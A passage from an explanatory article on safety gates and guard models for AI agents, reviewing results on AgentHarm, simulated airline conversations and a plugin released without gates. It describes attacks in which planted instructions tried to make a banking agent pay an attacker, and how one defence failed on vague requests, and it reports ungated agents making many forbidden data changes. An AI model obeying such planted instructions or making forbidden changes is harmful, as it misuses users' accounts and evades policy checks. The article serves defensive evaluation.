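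Some of the scores are also surprising. GPT-4o solved 63.1% of SWE-bench tasks with a tree built from other SWE-bench tasks, but 73.6% with a tree built from different benchmarks. The first tree should be at least as useful as the second, unless it was built from much less material. The gap was wider on GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, where the scores were 63.0% and 87.3%. Without the tree, the agent scored 58.7% in the main test. It's hard to see how steps from unrelated tasks could supply that much scientific knowledge, especially without web access. When Li and colleagues excluded whole software projects from the material for the tree, the agent solved 68.8% of the SWE-bench tasks, so the method doesn't seem to depend on having logs from the same project.

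### Gates and separate guard models

A common alternative to gates is a guard model, a second language model that reviews the agent's proposed actions. Li and colleagues didn't compare their system with one, and their gates already include Llama Guard 3. They tested the system on requests and attacks designed to cause harm. On AgentHarm, where a lower score means less harmful behavior, GPT-4o scored 71.8 alone, 19.0 with the global gates and 9.6 with the full system. The global gates again account for most of the improvement, but Li and colleagues didn't test a version without Llama Guard 3, so the results don't show how much came from the classifier and how much from the coded rules.

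The closest to a direct comparison is Chian and Zhai's driving simulation, where a fixed gated tree had a lower violation rate than a guard model. But the tree was only inspired by the log-based method, and the difference may be due to chance.

*NOMOS* offers a cleaner comparison, though without a tree. In 250 simulated airline conversations, one version used coded gates, and another used a language model that read the whole conversation before every change to the airline's data:

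| | Coded gates | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Average time per conversation | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |
| Guard model calls | 0 | 347 |

The success rates are effectively equal, but the guard model made conversations 74% longer. The result also depended on which model did the checking. With a locally run model as the guard, the agent solved only 16% of tasks in all five attempts, compared with 32% when it used the gates.

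The gates also reduced forbidden changes from 234 of 353 changes to 3 of 116. Such a large drop in total changes can mean that gates are blocking useful work, but the agent solved more tasks than the 39.2% it solved without gates. The gates did make some mistakes, such as blocking a cabin upgrade on a cheap ticket, which the airline's policy allows.

A language model can also write new rules for each request and leave the checking to code. *NOMOS* tested a system of this kind, Progent, on banking tasks where an attacker had planted instructions to misuse the account. The attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without protection, 5.6% with Progent and never with the fixed gates. Most of Progent's failures came from requests that didn't name the account to pay, such as paying a bill "like last month". Rules based on such a request could not exclude the attacker's account. The fixed gates allowed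 payments only to accounts that the user had named or already paid, so they also blocked a legitimate first payment to a company whose account number appeared only on its bill.

Guard models are more useful when a decision depends on meaning. Deciding whether an email is threatening requires some understanding of the text. LEASH uses a model to judge camera images for the same reason. For a rule such as "never delete anything outside the workspace", a few lines of code are faster and always give the same answer.

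### A public release without the gates

The paper's first author has released a version of the system as a plugin for OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. According to SourcePulse's *Plugin-GBT*, the plugin builds a tree from the user's logs, repairs failed steps while the computer is idle, and passes familiar tasks to a cheaper model. The author intentionally left the safety gates out of this version.

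Despite its name, the GBT plugin provides a behavior tree with no gates, and it comes with a cheaper model that may need them more. Other researchers could use the plugin to check whether a tree makes agents more successful and cheaper to run, but they would have to rebuild the gates to check the safety results. No one seems to have independently replicated either result.
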